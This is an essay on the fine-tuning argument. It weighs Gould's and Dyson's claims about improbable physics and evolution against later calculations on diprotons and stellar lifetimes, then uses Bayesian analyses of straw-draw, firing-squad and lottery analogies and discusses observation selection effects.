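In 1983, Carter and Gould both thought intelligence improbable, but for different reasons. Carter attributed the improbability to one or two transitions. This surprised him, because he had expected a long series of difficult steps, such as the evolution of the placenta. His best guess was that "many of the salient developments in our evolution were quite unnecessary", since a civilisation might equally have arisen among animals that lay eggs. On this view, the path to human beings was full of accidents, as Gould said, but they did little to make intelligence improbable, because other paths would also have led to it.

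Carter could be right about the bottlenecks even if later evolution is highly repeatable. Suppose complex cells arise on one suitable planet in a trillion, and natural selection then produces an intelligent animal almost every time. Intelligence would be extremely rare, but a replay starting in the Cambrian would usually produce it again, contrary to what Gould expected.

Gould could also be right without any hard steps. A hard step can have many chances to occur before the planet becomes uninhabitable, so hard steps affect the timing of life's history. But many of Gould's accidents are events that a lineage faces only once, such as an asteroid hitting or missing, or a rare group surviving an extinction or disappearing. Such events can make intelligence less probable without delaying it. If intelligence depended on 10,000 of them, each with a 99.9% chance of going the right way, its overall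 chance would be about one in 22,000.

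## What physics shows about a slightly different universe

Dyson's example of the nuclear force is about the laws of physics themselves, whereas asteroid impacts, mutations and extinctions are events that happen under laws already in place. Gould answered the example with an argument drawn from history, so we need to ask whether the strength of a force can be improbable in the way that a species is.

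### Constants without a history

A physical constant is a number that physicists measure and put into their equations. Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, counts at least 26 in the Standard Model, the theory that covers all known particles and every force except gravity. In that theory, no event set the strength of the strong nuclear force, so Gould's first step, which depends on a chain of earlier events, does not apply to it.

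*Multiverse Scenarios in Cosmology* (2010) notes that nobody knows whether the laws and constants of physics could have been different. If a deeper theory allows only one set of values for the constants, what Dyson called numerical accidents were inevitable.

In some theories of the early universe, the physical constants did result from a historical process. String theory, an attempt to describe all particles and forces together, seems to allow an enormous number of stable states for empty space, typically estimated at 10⁵⁰⁰. Each would have its own particle masses and force strengths. If the young universe settled into one of these states by chance, the strength of the nuclear force would be a contingent outcome after all, and a replay from before that moment would probably produce different physics. Wilson (2020) argues in *Anthropic Contingency* that if there is only one universe and chance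 fixed its constants, that universe was "preposterously lucky".

Even then, the analogy with a species is loose. A single event could fix all the constants at once, so the improbability would not build up over a long chain of events as it does in the history of life. It would depend on what share of the possible states permits life and how often a universe reaches each state, and nobody knows either. Theories in which the constants vary also go well beyond the cosmology that most physicists accept.

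Other numbers that matter for life may depend on a universe's history even if the particle masses do not. Adams notes, for example, that the ratio of matter to radiation may depend on how a particular universe expanded.

### Bound protons in the big bang

Dyson set out the case about the nuclear force in *Scientific American* in 1971, and *Binding the Diproton in Stars* (Barnes, 2015) quotes the passage. When two protons meet in the Sun, they can stay together only if one of them turns into a neutron, forming a deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen. This change requires the weak nuclear force, which makes the reaction about 10¹⁸ times slower than one that needs only the strong force. Dyson called this delay the "weak-interaction hangup" and thought we could not exist without it.

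Two protons come within 0.092 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy) of binding directly, while 2.2 MeV holds a deuteron together. The strong force would have to be an estimated 6% to 13% stronger to bind them, depending on the model. These bound pairs, called diprotons, would remove the delay. Physicists concluded that almost all the hydrogen would then turn into helium soon after the big bang, leaving none for water, and that any stars that did form would burn out almost at once.

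MacDonald and Mullan (2009), in *Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*, tested the first conclusion with a computer model of nuclear reactions in the early universe. They varied the strength of the strong force and the estimated rate at which protons would pair up. Hydrogen survived because a stronger force also binds the deuteron more tightly, and the deuteron always remains more tightly bound than the diproton.

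In one of their cases, the force is 44% stronger. Breaking a deuteron apart then takes about 10 MeV, so deuterons can form while the universe is still extremely hot. They quickly fuse into ordinary helium, 90% of it within the universe's first eight seconds, using up the free neutrons. Breaking a diproton apart takes only 0.7 MeV, so energetic photons, the particles of light, keep destroying diprotons until the universe is about 100 seconds old. Diprotons then accumulate for a while and decay into deuterons, but by then the universe is too cool for the deuterons to fuse any further.

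At the pairing rate MacDonald and Mullan considered most likely, increasing the force by up to about 50% still left more than half of the usual hydrogen. R. A. W. Bradford also challenged the old claim in 2009. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) cites both papers in calling such claims "probably exaggerated", because they were based on the assumption that protons would pair with each other as readily as with neutrons.

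Adams, Howe and colleagues (2021) rechecked this point in *Effects of Bound Diprotons and Enhanced Nuclear Reaction Rates on Stellar Evolution*, and estimated that if diprotons were only weakly bound, the big bang would leave about as much hydrogen and helium as it did in our universe. The first half of the diproton argument therefore fails, unless the force is far stronger than binding two protons requires.

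### Stars that burn through the strong force

The second conclusion overlooks how a star regulates itself. If reactions in the core release energy faster than it escapes from the surface, the core expands and cools, and the reactions slow down. The star settles at the core temperature that makes the two rates equal. Its lifetime is at most about

t = εMc² / L

where M is the star's mass, c is the speed of light, ε is the fraction of the star's rest energy that its fuel can release, and L is its luminosity, the rate at which it radiates energy. The luminosity depends mainly on how quickly energy can leak out through the gas. A reaction that is 10¹⁸ times faster at a given temperature therefore does not make the star's life 10¹⁸ times shorter.

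Barnes tested this using known nuclear physics. He modelled a star in our universe that contains equal numbers of protons and deuterons, which can fuse without the weak force. Its core was ten to a hundred times cooler than an ordinary star's and at least 10,000 times less dense. For a given mass, its luminosity was within a factor of about three of an ordinary star's, and it lived a fifth to a tenth as long. Barnes concluded that there was no "diproton disaster". The model was simple and used a stand-in for diprotons, so it left room for a fuller test.

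Adams and colleagues tested this by simulating stars in which protons pair directly, making the first reaction 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ times faster than in our universe. A star of the Sun's mass burned its hydrogen for about a billion years, roughly a tenth as long as the Sun will. Evolution on Earth took about four times that long to produce us. Smaller stars lasted longer, however. One with 30% of the Sun's mass had roughly the Sun's brightness and lifespan, and some of the smallest lasted trillions of years. They also varied the reaction's speed over 21 powers of ten for the star with 30% of the Sun's mass, and its lifetime changed only with the logarithm of the speed.

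These simulations are incomplete because a stronger nuclear force would affect every nucleus, but Adams and colleagues changed only the binding of pairs of protons and pairs of neutrons. Stars make carbon by fusing three helium nuclei, at a rate that depends on a particular energy level of the carbon nucleus. According to Barnes, changing the combined mass of the light quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, by only 2–3% would move that level enough to significantly change how much carbon stars make. Binding the diproton this way would require reducing that mass by about 25%, which would probably leave a universe with almost no carbon or oxygen.

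So a universe with diprotons could have plenty of hydrogen and long-lived stars but still lack the elements that living things are made of. This limit is also uncertain. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* points out that if a shift in the energy level left red giant stars making very little oxygen, more massive and hotter stars might make it instead.

Dyson's claim about a weaker nuclear force has held up better. A reduction of about 4% would unbind the deuteron, the first product of fusion in the Sun. Barnes and Lewis (2017), in *Producing the Deuteron in Stars*, call this the most definite boundary they found between universes that probably permit life and those that probably do not. Without stable deuterons, a ball of gas can cool rapidly by emitting neutrinos, which escape almost freely. Yet Adams includes unstable deuterium among the cases in which viable universes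 still exist over a range of values. Grohs, Howe and Adams (2018), in *Universes without the Weak Force*, conclude that a universe with no weak force at all, and therefore without Dyson's hangup, could still be habitable.

### The distance between stars

Dyson's other example, the distance between neighbouring stars, is a local condition, not a law. In the cores of dense star clusters, stars are more than ten times closer together than near the Sun. If such places are too dangerous for life, we should expect to find ourselves somewhere else, and we do not need other universes to explain why we do. The spacing also resulted from the long series of events that formed galaxies and stars. Gould's reply therefore suits this example much better than it suits the nuclear force.

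The average spacing does depend on a condition that applies to the whole universe. Galaxies grew from slight differences in density in the early universe, of about one part in 100,000. Physicists call the size of these differences Q. In the standard account of how galaxies form, a larger Q makes them form earlier and more compactly, so that

density ∝ Q³, and therefore distance between stars ∝ 1/Q

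if the stars are packed in proportion to the rest of the matter. Dyson's tenfold reduction in distance then corresponds to a Q of about 10⁻⁴. Barnes reports that Max Tegmark and Martin Rees proposed this value as the upper limit in 1998, for much the same reason as Dyson: other stars would disrupt planetary systems too soon. Their lower limit was 10⁻⁶, below which galaxies would not form.

Adams allows Q to be more than 1,000 times its actual value, far above that upper limit. One reason to accept a higher limit is that density varies within a galaxy. In the outskirts of Adams's model galaxies, density falls with about the fourth power of the distance from the centre, so even a very dense galaxy has sparse regions where a planet could keep its orbit.

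### How wide the ranges are

Adams finds similarly wide ranges for some other quantities. The strength of gravity can vary by a factor of more than ten billion, and the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, by a factor of about 10,000. The mass of the down quark can vary by a factor of only about seven. Universes within these ranges can have the structures that life needs, such as galaxies, long-lived stars and planets, but life might still fail to begin in many of them.

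One older limit no longer applies at all. Some stars carry heat outwards by churning and others by radiation. By a rough estimate, both kinds exist only because the strength of gravity is close to the fine-structure constant raised to the 20th power, so a modest change in that constant would leave only one kind. Physicists once argued that planets could form only around churning stars, but astronomers have since found them around stars that do not churn, and even around pulsars, the collapsed remains of exploded stars. Planets form in the discs of gas and dust around young stars.

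Life might also be possible in universes very unlike ours. If Q were about 3,200 times larger, particles of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of a galaxy's mass, could collide and destroy each other, releasing enough energy to warm planets as strongly as the Sun warms the Earth. Nobody has explored every combination of values, so we cannot infer from the ranges around our own how much of the full set of possible universes could support life.

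Barnes describes fine-tuning with much smaller numbers. He writes that the energy of empty space must lie within one part in 10¹¹⁰ of its natural range, or gravity could not form any structures. Adams agrees that this energy is extremely small, about 120 powers of ten below some theoretical expectations, but finds that it could be a million times larger or smaller without catastrophe if Q, the amplitude of the early universe's density fluctuations, could change too. Their accounts of the physics are fairly close. Their numbers differ because Adams compares the permitted values with the value in our universe, while Barnes compares them with the whole range that physical theory can handle.

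### From a narrow range to a small probability

Neither comparison gives a probability. For that, we also need to know how likely a constant was to take each possible value. If x is the constant and p(x) is its probability density, then

P(x permits life) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over the life-permitting values

A narrow range of life-permitting values is improbable only if most of the probability lies outside it. According to Adams, nobody knows the probability distribution for any of the constants. If each constant could only have had its actual value, the probability of life-permitting physics is one, however narrow the range.

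If a constant could have any value from zero upwards, those values can't all be equally likely. Probabilities must add up to one, but over an infinite range a constant density adds up to infinity if it is above zero, and to zero if it is zero. We could instead treat all values from 0 to R as equally likely and let R grow. The probability that the constant falls in a life-permitting range of width w is then w/R, which shrinks towards zero however large w is, so we would have to be just as surprised to find the constant in a range a trillion times wider.

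Barnes replies that physical theory limits the range. Without a quantum theory of gravity, physicists cannot reliably predict what would happen if a particle's mass exceeded the Planck mass, about 10¹⁹ times the mass of a proton. He therefore considers only masses between zero and the Planck mass. This makes the range finite, but the Planck mass is only where our theories stop being reliable, and larger masses may still be possible.

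A finite range also leaves open which quantity we should spread the probability over. Barnes found that stars burning through the strong force last only millions of years unless the strength of gravity is below about 10⁻³⁰. He measured that strength as the square of the proton's mass divided by the Planck mass, so its highest value within his range is 1. The same limit gives very different probabilities:

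| What we treat as equally likely | Probability that gravity is weak enough |
|---|---|
| Every strength of gravity from 0 to 1 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Every proton mass from 0 to the Planck mass | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Every power of ten in the strength of gravity from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 1 | 1/2 |

Nothing in the physics tells us which row to use, and the lower limit in the last row is arbitrary.

Earman asks why a measure of this kind should count as a probability. Coins are actually tossed, but for universes he imagines a "Cosmic Dart Board" on which each point is a possible universe. A small area of the board is improbable only if somebody throws a dart at random, and we have no evidence that anyone did. He adds that if the small numbers merely express our ignorance, we could remove the puzzle by learning more.

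Barnes (2017), in *Testing the Multiverse*, accepts that numbers such as 10⁻¹¹⁰ are attempts "to quantify our ignorance". This is a legitimate use of probability, since people often have to reason about quantities they do not know. But two people who know the same physics can reasonably start with different distributions, and the table shows how much their answers may differ.

If chance events in the early universe fixed the constants, the physics of those events would supply the missing probability distribution for their values. A theory of those events would make Gould's analogy with history work, and it might also let somebody calculate how improbable our universe was. Without such a theory, Gould had no basis for treating our laws of nature as one more absurdly unlikely outcome, and nobody had a basis for inferring design from their improbability.

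### An argument that outlived its examples

Wallace inferred design from a small universe and Dyson inferred it from a vast one, and Gould thought this counted against the inference. The examples have changed again since then. The danger from diprotons now looks as doubtful as Wallace's belief in a central Sun, and defenders of fine-tuning can point to carbon or the energy of empty space instead. According to Adams and colleagues, most people who wrote about the diproton repeated earlier claims without detailed calculations. That is a good reason to be cautious about any single example until someone has done the calculation.

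The failure of Wallace's astronomy is a weaker reason to reject the fine-tuning argument as a whole. Wallace relied on the Sun's position, which could be special in a universe with countless other positions. The binding of the deuteron is a matter of physical law and, as far as anybody knows, is the same everywhere, so we can learn little about it from Wallace's failure. Defenders of fine-tuning have also responded to evidence. Barnes, who is one of them, published a calculation that undermined one of its best-known examples, the diproton, though he argued in the same paper that carbon production sets limits about as tight as the diproton had seemed to set.

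## When an improbable outcome calls for an explanation

Even if physicists had found the missing probability distribution for the constants, and it had made a universe with life extremely improbable, Gould could still have replied that something had to happen.

Gould was right that a low probability is not by itself evidence against chance. Every exact sequence of a hundred coin tosses is extremely improbable, so if that were enough to show that a coin was unfair, we would have to conclude that every coin is unfair.

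A hundred heads in a row would still make anyone suspect the coin, even though a fair coin is as likely to produce that sequence as any other of the same length. A two-headed coin would produce it every time, and could never produce a sequence containing tails. If you start by thinking that one coin in a billion has two heads, then after a hundred heads in a row, the odds are about 10²¹ to 1 that yours is one of them.

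*Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* makes the same comparison with lotteries. Nobody is suspicious when a woman wins a lottery with a billion tickets, because somebody had to win. If she wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each, people will suspect fraud, though the probability is again one in a billion. Suppose the same thousand people enter all three, and anyone who rigs them is equally likely to pick any of the thousand as the winner. Her chance of winning all three is then one in a thousand if they were rigged and one in a billion if they were fair, so her wins favour fraud by a million to one. In the billion-ticket lottery, her chance is one in a billion whether the draw is fair or rigged by someone equally likely to pick any ticket-holder, so her win is no evidence of fraud.

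### The shortest of a million straws

In his textbook *Metaphysics* (1993), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen attacked an argument like Gould's, calling it "one of the most annoyingly obtuse arguments in the history of philosophy". He imagined somebody comparing the universe to a machine with dials that have to be set to something. Every setting is as unlikely as any other, so the person concludes that the actual one should surprise nobody. Some people add that with most other settings, nobody would have been there to wonder about it, much as Gould said of his universe of diprotons.

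Van Inwagen answered this argument with a story. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, all of different lengths. Unless you draw the shortest, an executioner will kill you so quickly that you never learn you have failed. You draw, and find that you are alive and holding the shortest straw. Van Inwagen thought the only reasonable conclusion was that some unknown benefactor had rigged the draw. He called it silly to reply that you had to draw some straw, and that the shortest was no more improbable than the 256,057th-shortest.

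Bayes' theorem shows how far he was right. If a benefactor rigged the draw, you were certain to get the shortest straw. If the draw was random, you had one chance in 1,048,576. The ratio of the likelihoods is therefore 1,048,576, and

odds of rigging after the draw = odds of rigging before the draw × 1,048,576

| Probability of rigging before the draw | Odds after drawing the shortest straw |
|---|---|
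| 1 in 10,000 | About 105 to 1 for rigging |
| 1 in a million | About even |
| 1 in a billion | About 950 to 1 for chance |

The draw is equally strong evidence in all three rows, but whether you should then believe in a benefactor depends on how plausible one was beforehand. If you had inspected the straws yourself and nobody else had been near them, you might reasonably start with a one-in-a-billion probability of a benefactor and conclude that you had been extremely lucky.

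A spectator who sees you draw the 256,057th-shortest straw can rule out the hypothesis that a benefactor rigged the draw to save you, because a benefactor would not have arranged this result. Somebody may have rigged the draw for another reason. But if the spectator has no idea which straw such a person would favour, each straw has a probability of one in 1,048,576 under this hypothesis, the same as in a fair draw. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the result does not change the spectator's odds that the draw was rigged in this way rather than fair.

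We could suppose that the draw was rigged by someone with a passion for the 256,057th-shortest straw, which would have made this result certain. But the spectator had no more reason to expect that passion than a passion for any other straw, so this hypothesis has only 1/1,048,576 of the probability of rigging by someone with unknown tastes. Multiplying by the ratio of 1,048,576 cancels that reduction.

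Gould's premise is true in this story, since every straw is equally improbable, but his conclusion does not follow. Drawing one of the straws is strong evidence of rigging, because we can think of someone who might have wanted you to draw it.

### Surviving a firing squad

An outcome may call for an explanation even if you could not have observed any other. Leslie (1989), in *Universes*, asks whether life should surprise us, given that nobody would be around to ask about a universe without it. Leslie's best-known answer is a story about an execution, which First Things' *Fine-Tuning an Argument and a Universe* repeats from the philosopher William Lane Craig. A firing squad of 100 trained marksmen aims at your heart and fires, and you survive. You could not have observed your own death, but you would still have good reason to think that the marksmen had meant to miss.

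If each marksman misses one shot in a hundred, and the misses are independent, the probability that all 100 miss by accident is 10⁻²⁰⁰. A plot to spare you is a better explanation if it was initially even slightly more probable than that. The misses might not be independent, because fog or faulty ammunition could have spoiled every shot, but then the fog or the ammunition would explain your survival.

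The shooting had to produce some exact pattern of bullet holes, and every exact pattern was improbable. But it was almost certain that at least one bullet would hit you. Gould's remark that something has to happen is true of exact patterns, but it gives no reason to expect one that leaves you alive.

The philosopher Elliott Sober denied that the prisoner could infer a plot. He argued that the prisoner must have survived to observe the result, so the observation has a probability of one whether or not the marksmen meant to miss. On this view, a spectator could still infer a plot from the prisoner's survival.

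Jonathan Weisberg objected in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that Sober would also have to reject plainly correct inferences in more ordinary situations. He thought Sober was confused about what to treat as background information when working out a likelihood. If we include the prisoner's survival in the background, its probability is one under every hypothesis. But we could make any evidence worthless in the same way, by assuming it from the start.

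Sober later accepted that the prisoner could infer a plot, because the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have asked then how likely survival was. Sober still rejected the comparison with the universe, since nobody existed before the physical constants had their values.

### Guinness, railway tracks and a sleeper

In 1998 Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson had pointed to a similar difference when discussing arguments like van Inwagen's. Nick Bostrom, replying to them in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, lists it as one of three ways they thought the straws differed from the universe.

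Carlson and Olsson noted that the conclusion depends on how probable a benefactor was beforehand. Bostrom agreed, but the same is true of the universe, so this does not undermine the comparison. Van Inwagen did not claim that his story could settle how plausible a designer is.

Carlson and Olsson also argued that we know roughly how intelligent life arose from lifeless matter, whereas the story leaves out what led you to draw the shortest straw. Suppose we could trace your choice back through a day of ordinary causes, and a crucial one was that you drank exactly two pints of Guinness the night before. They thought it would be unreasonable to conclude that somebody had made you drink two pints so that you would draw that straw.

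Bostrom replied that we reject rigging in this case because hardly anybody could have predicted what two pints of Guinness would lead to, not because we know the causes. He imagined straws scattered over a huge area, each at the end of its own railway track, with all the tracks starting from one station. Your track had no branches, so you can explain exactly how you reached the shortest straw, but a benefactor could easily have put you on that track.

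This matters for Gould because he thought the history of life depended on countless small events. If so, a mind that set the constants and then left the universe alone would have needed extraordinary foresight to produce intelligent life on a particular planet. It would have needed much less if evolution often produces intelligence, or if there were so many planets that intelligent life was bound to evolve on some of them. Bostrom points out that people who believe in a designer usually credit it with superhuman knowledge, so the difficulty is not decisive for them.

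The remaining objection, the closest to Sober's, is that nobody could have picked out life as a special outcome before there was any life, whereas you could think about the shortest straw before you drew it. Bostrom answered with another version of the story. In a lifeless universe, a simple machine picks a straw at random. You have lain unconscious in an incubator since the beginning of time, and will wake only if the machine picks the shortest straw. You wake up and learn how the machine works.

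Bostrom's intuition was that you should be surprised that the machine picked the shortest straw, though he admitted that the case was less obvious than van Inwagen's. The case does at least show that an outcome can call for an explanation even if nobody predicted it. Predictions are useful because they stop us from inventing a special pattern after seeing the result. In the incubator, the machine's wiring makes the shortest straw special whether or not anybody has thought about it. We still need to ask what makes life special among the things a universe could contain.

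### Attempts to define surprise

One answer is that life is surprising in a way that a universe full of radiation or diprotons is not. This works as an argument only if we can say what makes an outcome surprising without already assuming that life needs an explanation.

In the 1920s, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that we refuse to call an event a coincidence when learning of it would make us give up our existing system of chances. This can happen even if the system made the event no less probable than the alternatives. For example, we would stop believing that a monkey types at random if it produced "Give me a banana!", but not if it produced a jumble of the same length. Ramsey's account describes how we react to the two results but does not explain why we should react differently.

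Paul Horwich went further in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). Write E for the surprising statement, C for what we had believed about the circumstances, and K for a rival account of them. In Bostrom's version of Horwich's analysis, E is surprising when it meets four conditions:

1. P(E) ≈ 0, so E was very improbable.
2. P(C | E) ≪ P(C), so learning E makes our earlier belief much less probable.
3. P(E | K) ≈ 1, so the rival account makes E almost certain.
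4. P(K) is small but not too small.

Drawing the shortest straw meets all four conditions if the probability of rigging was 1 in 10,000 beforehand. Allowing for both luck and rigging, you had about a 1 in 9,900 chance of drawing it. Rigging was unlikely but not absurd, and it would have made the result certain. Once you have drawn the straw, the probability that the draw was random therefore falls from 99.99% to about 0.9%.

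George Schlesinger objected that an event can be surprising even when nobody has a rival explanation to offer. For example, a tornado might touch down in three places and destroy one house in each, and the three houses might turn out to be the only buildings one man owned. There is no obvious explanation, which may be why the news astonishes us.

*Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* (Baras, 2018) defends Horwich's approach against this objection by separating surprise from a reason to believe that something has an explanation. Winning a million dollars in a lottery would surprise you but give you no reason to think it wasn't luck. If a coin has landed heads a thousand times, another head won't surprise you, but it still needs explaining. If an oracle assures you that a die is fair and the next ten rolls all land on five, you might be more astonished than ever, but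 you should accept that it was a coincidence, and the same applies to the tornado.

Bostrom's objection is more damaging to people who want to base an argument about the universe on surprise. A universe containing nothing but one exact pattern of radiation would be as improbable as ours, so it meets the first condition. If it also counted heavily against chance, and some rival account made it nearly certain, it would be just as surprising as a universe with life. Anyone who thinks it is not surprising must therefore assign different probabilities in the two cases, and needs a reason for the difference. It would be circular to answer that life is surprising and radiation is not. If they have another reason, they can put the probabilities straight into Bayes' theorem without mentioning surprise.

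Gould's example of diprotons makes the same point as Bostrom's example of radiation. We can treat life, but not diprotons, as evidence of a mind only if we have a reason to think that a mind would be more likely to choose life than diprotons.

### Whether any fact calls for explanation

Many philosophers believe that certain facts call for explanation, and that a theory is less credible if it treats such a fact as a coincidence. Baras found such arguments in debates about God, other universes, morality and mathematics. These arguments often rely on Horwich, although Horwich argued that surprising predictions have no special value as evidence.

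Baras finds two ideas in Horwich, one of which is that a fact calls for explanation if it throws doubt on our earlier beliefs about the circumstances. Baras thinks this gets the order backwards. When a die lands on five ten times in a row, we doubt that it is fair because we think the run must have an explanation. If the run called for explanation only because we already doubted the die, we could not use that need for explanation as our reason for the doubt.

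The other idea is that a fact calls for explanation if some rival hypothesis would make it probable. Baras considers a die that lands 3535353535. Perhaps a magician controls the die and likes this sequence, but we could imagine such a magician for any sequence. We might exclude rivals that were too implausible to begin with, but then probability theory would be enough, and saying that E calls for explanation would add nothing. For example, if E has a probability of 0.01, and a rival with the same prior probability gives E a probability of 0.9, then learning E raises the probability of the rival from 0.01 to 0.9.

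Ordinary probability can deal with the alternating threes and fives too. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that somebody who likes simple patterns controls the die, and that this person is equally likely to choose any of a thousand such patterns. The sequence then has a probability of one in a thousand if that person controls the die, and about one in 60 million if the die is fair. The resulting odds are about 6 to 1 that somebody controls the die. A jumbled sequence would not make control likely. These figures are only illustrative, but the calculation needs only Bayes' theorem and an assumption about what people tend to like.

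In *Calling for Explanation* (2022), Baras concluded that the phrase is a sometimes misleading figure of speech and does not name a basic property of facts. This seems right for the straws, the firing squad and the lotteries. In each case, an explanation other than chance was plausible enough at the start and made the result much more probable than chance did.

Some cases fit this less well, because we can reasonably doubt that something is a coincidence before anybody has thought of an alternative. Physicists may feel this way about a theory with about twenty adjustable constants, but Bostrom points out that this is a general preference for simple theories. We would have the same reason to look for a theory with fewer constants if life could exist whatever their values were. A theory with only one constant could be simple and still be fine-tuned for life.

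The philosopher Cory Juhl argued in 2006 that fine-tuning should not surprise us. A living thing depends on many varied, independent facts, and we should expect anything like that to be impossible if some of those facts were slightly different. We therefore do not need a god or many universes to explain why life is so sensitive to the physical constants.

Juhl is probably right about the sensitivity. It may be no surprise that life needs precise conditions, but that does not explain why the universe meets them. Similarly, nobody is surprised that a good combination lock opens to only one combination out of a million, but we would be surprised if a stranger opened it at the first attempt.

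### What a mind would choose

Leslie (1988), in *The Prerequisites of Life in Our Universe*, imagines a wasp on a wall, surrounded by a wide area with no other insects. A single bullet hits the wasp. We can infer that an expert probably fired it, even if insects crowd some distant part of the wall. Likewise, Leslie argues, we need only compare our universe with others that have similar laws but different constants, and can ignore very different ones.

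The inference also depends on what shooters tend to aim at. A bullet that hits one particular speck of bare plaster is just as improbable, but nobody would take it as evidence of expert shooting, because nobody would aim there. Van Inwagen's example of the benefactor and Leslie's of the firing squad depend on a similar assumption. We think somebody may have rigged the draw, or told the marksmen to miss, because we know people sometimes want to save a life.

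Gould doubted that we can assume anything similar about a bodiless mind. He said he knew of no scientific evidence for or against such a mind, and if we have no evidence that it exists, we presumably have none about whether it would prefer life to diprotons. His doubt challenges the likelihood of life on the design hypothesis, P(life | design), and points to a difference between the straws and the universe that Carlson and Olsson's three objections omit.

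Sober developed the same challenge using the eye. We can infer a watchmaker from a watch because we know a lot about what human beings want and can make. To compare design with chance as explanations of the eye, we need the probability that a designer would produce an eye. Sober argued that we cannot say whether this probability is high or low without independent information about the designer's aims and abilities, because the designer might have been unable to make an eye or might not have wanted to.

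He made the same complaint about Gould. Gould had argued in an essay that the panda's clumsy thumb, an enlarged wrist bone it uses to strip bamboo, was evidence for evolution because a sensible God would have made a better one. This argument assumes that we know what God would want for pandas, and Gould's own question about diprotons is a good reply to it.

Some people reply to Sober that archaeologists can recognise a tool without knowing what it was for. But archaeologists know a great deal about the people who made tools, including the size of their hands and the materials they worked with. A mind that chose the laws of physics might have nothing in common with us.

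A better answer is that design does not need to make life likely. Suppose the probability of life is 10⁻³⁰ by chance, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that a mind would choose a universe with life. The evidence then favours design by 10²⁴ to 1. The prior odds of design still matter, but very few people who think design possible would put them low enough to cancel that ratio.

We can avoid this result only by assuming much less about what the mind would choose. If we treat it as equally likely to choose any of the possible universes, life is no more probable under design than under chance, and the ratio is one. The spectator who had no idea which straw somebody might favour was in the same position. The dispute is therefore about whether a mind is at all likely to care more about life than about other things a universe might contain. The minds we know care about other minds, but they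 all belong to social animals, which evolved reasons to care that a bodiless mind would not share.

Believers can also specify the designer's character. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that a perfectly good God would have reason to create embodied creatures who could choose between good and evil. Leslie's creative ethical principle would also favour life, if living things are good. Each of these hypotheses makes life much more probable than chance does.

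But adding a character to the designer has a cost. Write D for the hypothesis that some mind chose the universe, and W for the claim that it wanted life and could produce it. The likelihood of life becomes one if we assume both D and W, but their combined probability beforehand is lower than that of D alone:

P(D and W) = P(D) × P(W | D)

Suppose we give D a probability of one in 1,000 and think that one possible mind in ten would want life. The narrower hypothesis then has a prior probability of one in 10,000 and a likelihood of one. The broader one has a prior of one in 1,000 and, if minds that do not want life never produce it, a likelihood of one in ten. Prior times likelihood is one in 10,000 for both, so we gain nothing by choosing the narrower hypothesis unless we have a separate reason to believe W.

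It would be especially easy to choose the designer's wishes to match the universe we already believe in. Wallace thought the mind behind the universe would have wanted only one inhabited world, because many would be monotonous in a universe whose main characteristic was endless variety. Dyson had no objection to life on many worlds. If each had assumed a designer whose wishes suited his own astronomy, both could have given their universes a high likelihood under design, although the two universes were incompatible.

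Once we give the designer a character, we have to accept what else that character would lead us to expect. A mind good enough to want living things would presumably not want them to suffer. Leslie grants that evil is a serious difficulty for belief in a God who keeps correcting the world, unless there are strong moral reasons for not correcting more of it. If we count life as evidence for a good designer, we must also consider how likely parasites and childhood cancer would be if such a designer existed.

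### How much of Gould's argument is left

Gould's argument fails as a general rule for dismissing improbable events. If it worked, it would also dismiss the shortest straw, the three lotteries and the hundred marksmen. He was right that we cannot infer a mind from improbability alone, but defenders of design can accept this and still say that life is much more probable if there is a mind.

The part of Gould's argument that survives is about likelihoods. Anyone who infers a mind from the conditions for life has to give a reason to think that such a mind would probably have chosen them, or at least was more likely to choose them than chance was to produce them. The existence of life cannot be that reason by itself. Gould made this point in a series of questions, which show that the improbability of life under chance has to be compared with its probability under design. They do not show that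 life is improbable under design.

How hard Gould's questions are to answer depends on what someone already believes. A person who has other grounds for believing in a God who loves living creatures can give P(life | design) a fairly high value and treat fine-tuning as further evidence, subject to doubts about whether we can assign a probability to the constants at all. Starting from physics alone and inferring a mind about which we know nothing else is much harder. Dyson came closer to this second approach when he moved from numerical accidents to the importance of mind, and Gould's questions are a good reply to him.

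They do not answer someone who explains the same accidents by supposing that there are many universes, because that explanation does not depend on anyone's preferences.

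## What observers can infer from their own existence

If astronomers picked one suitable planet at random and found intelligent beings on it, they would have good evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The Earth is a suitable planet with intelligent beings on it, but we did not pick it at random. Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, no matter how rarely it evolves elsewhere.

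This observation selection effect weakens the most natural reply to Gould, that intelligent life cannot be absurdly unlikely because we exist. It also weakens Wallace's inference that long odds point to a guiding mind, because a large enough universe would probably contain intelligent beings somewhere even if they were unlikely to evolve on any given planet. How much it weakens either argument depends on the number of planets and on a disputed rule about how observers should reason.

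### One planet or a trillion

Suppose that on one hypothesis intelligence arises on half of all suitable planets, and on another it arises on one in a billion. If the universe contains only one suitable planet, the probability that observers exist is 0.5 on the first hypothesis and 10⁻⁹ on the second, so our existence favours the first by 500 million to 1. We could not have observed intelligence failing to arise, but, like the prisoner who survives the firing squad, we can still ask how probable our existence was.

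Suppose there are a trillion suitable planets. We would then expect 500 billion inhabited planets under the first hypothesis and about a thousand under the second. Even under the second, the chance that no planet is inhabited is only about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴. Since both hypotheses make it practically certain that somebody exists somewhere, knowing only that somebody does favours neither.

Each of us also knows "I exist", and philosophers disagree about what this adds. In *Anthropic Principles*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom proposes the Self-Sampling Assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. On both hypotheses, every such observer finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so with a trillion planets, your existence still favours neither hypothesis.

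A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, also favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they predict. On this view, you might never have existed, and you are more likely to exist if there are more observers. If every inhabited planet has the same number of observers, the first hypothesis predicts 500 million times as many as the second, so your existence favours it by 500 million to 1.

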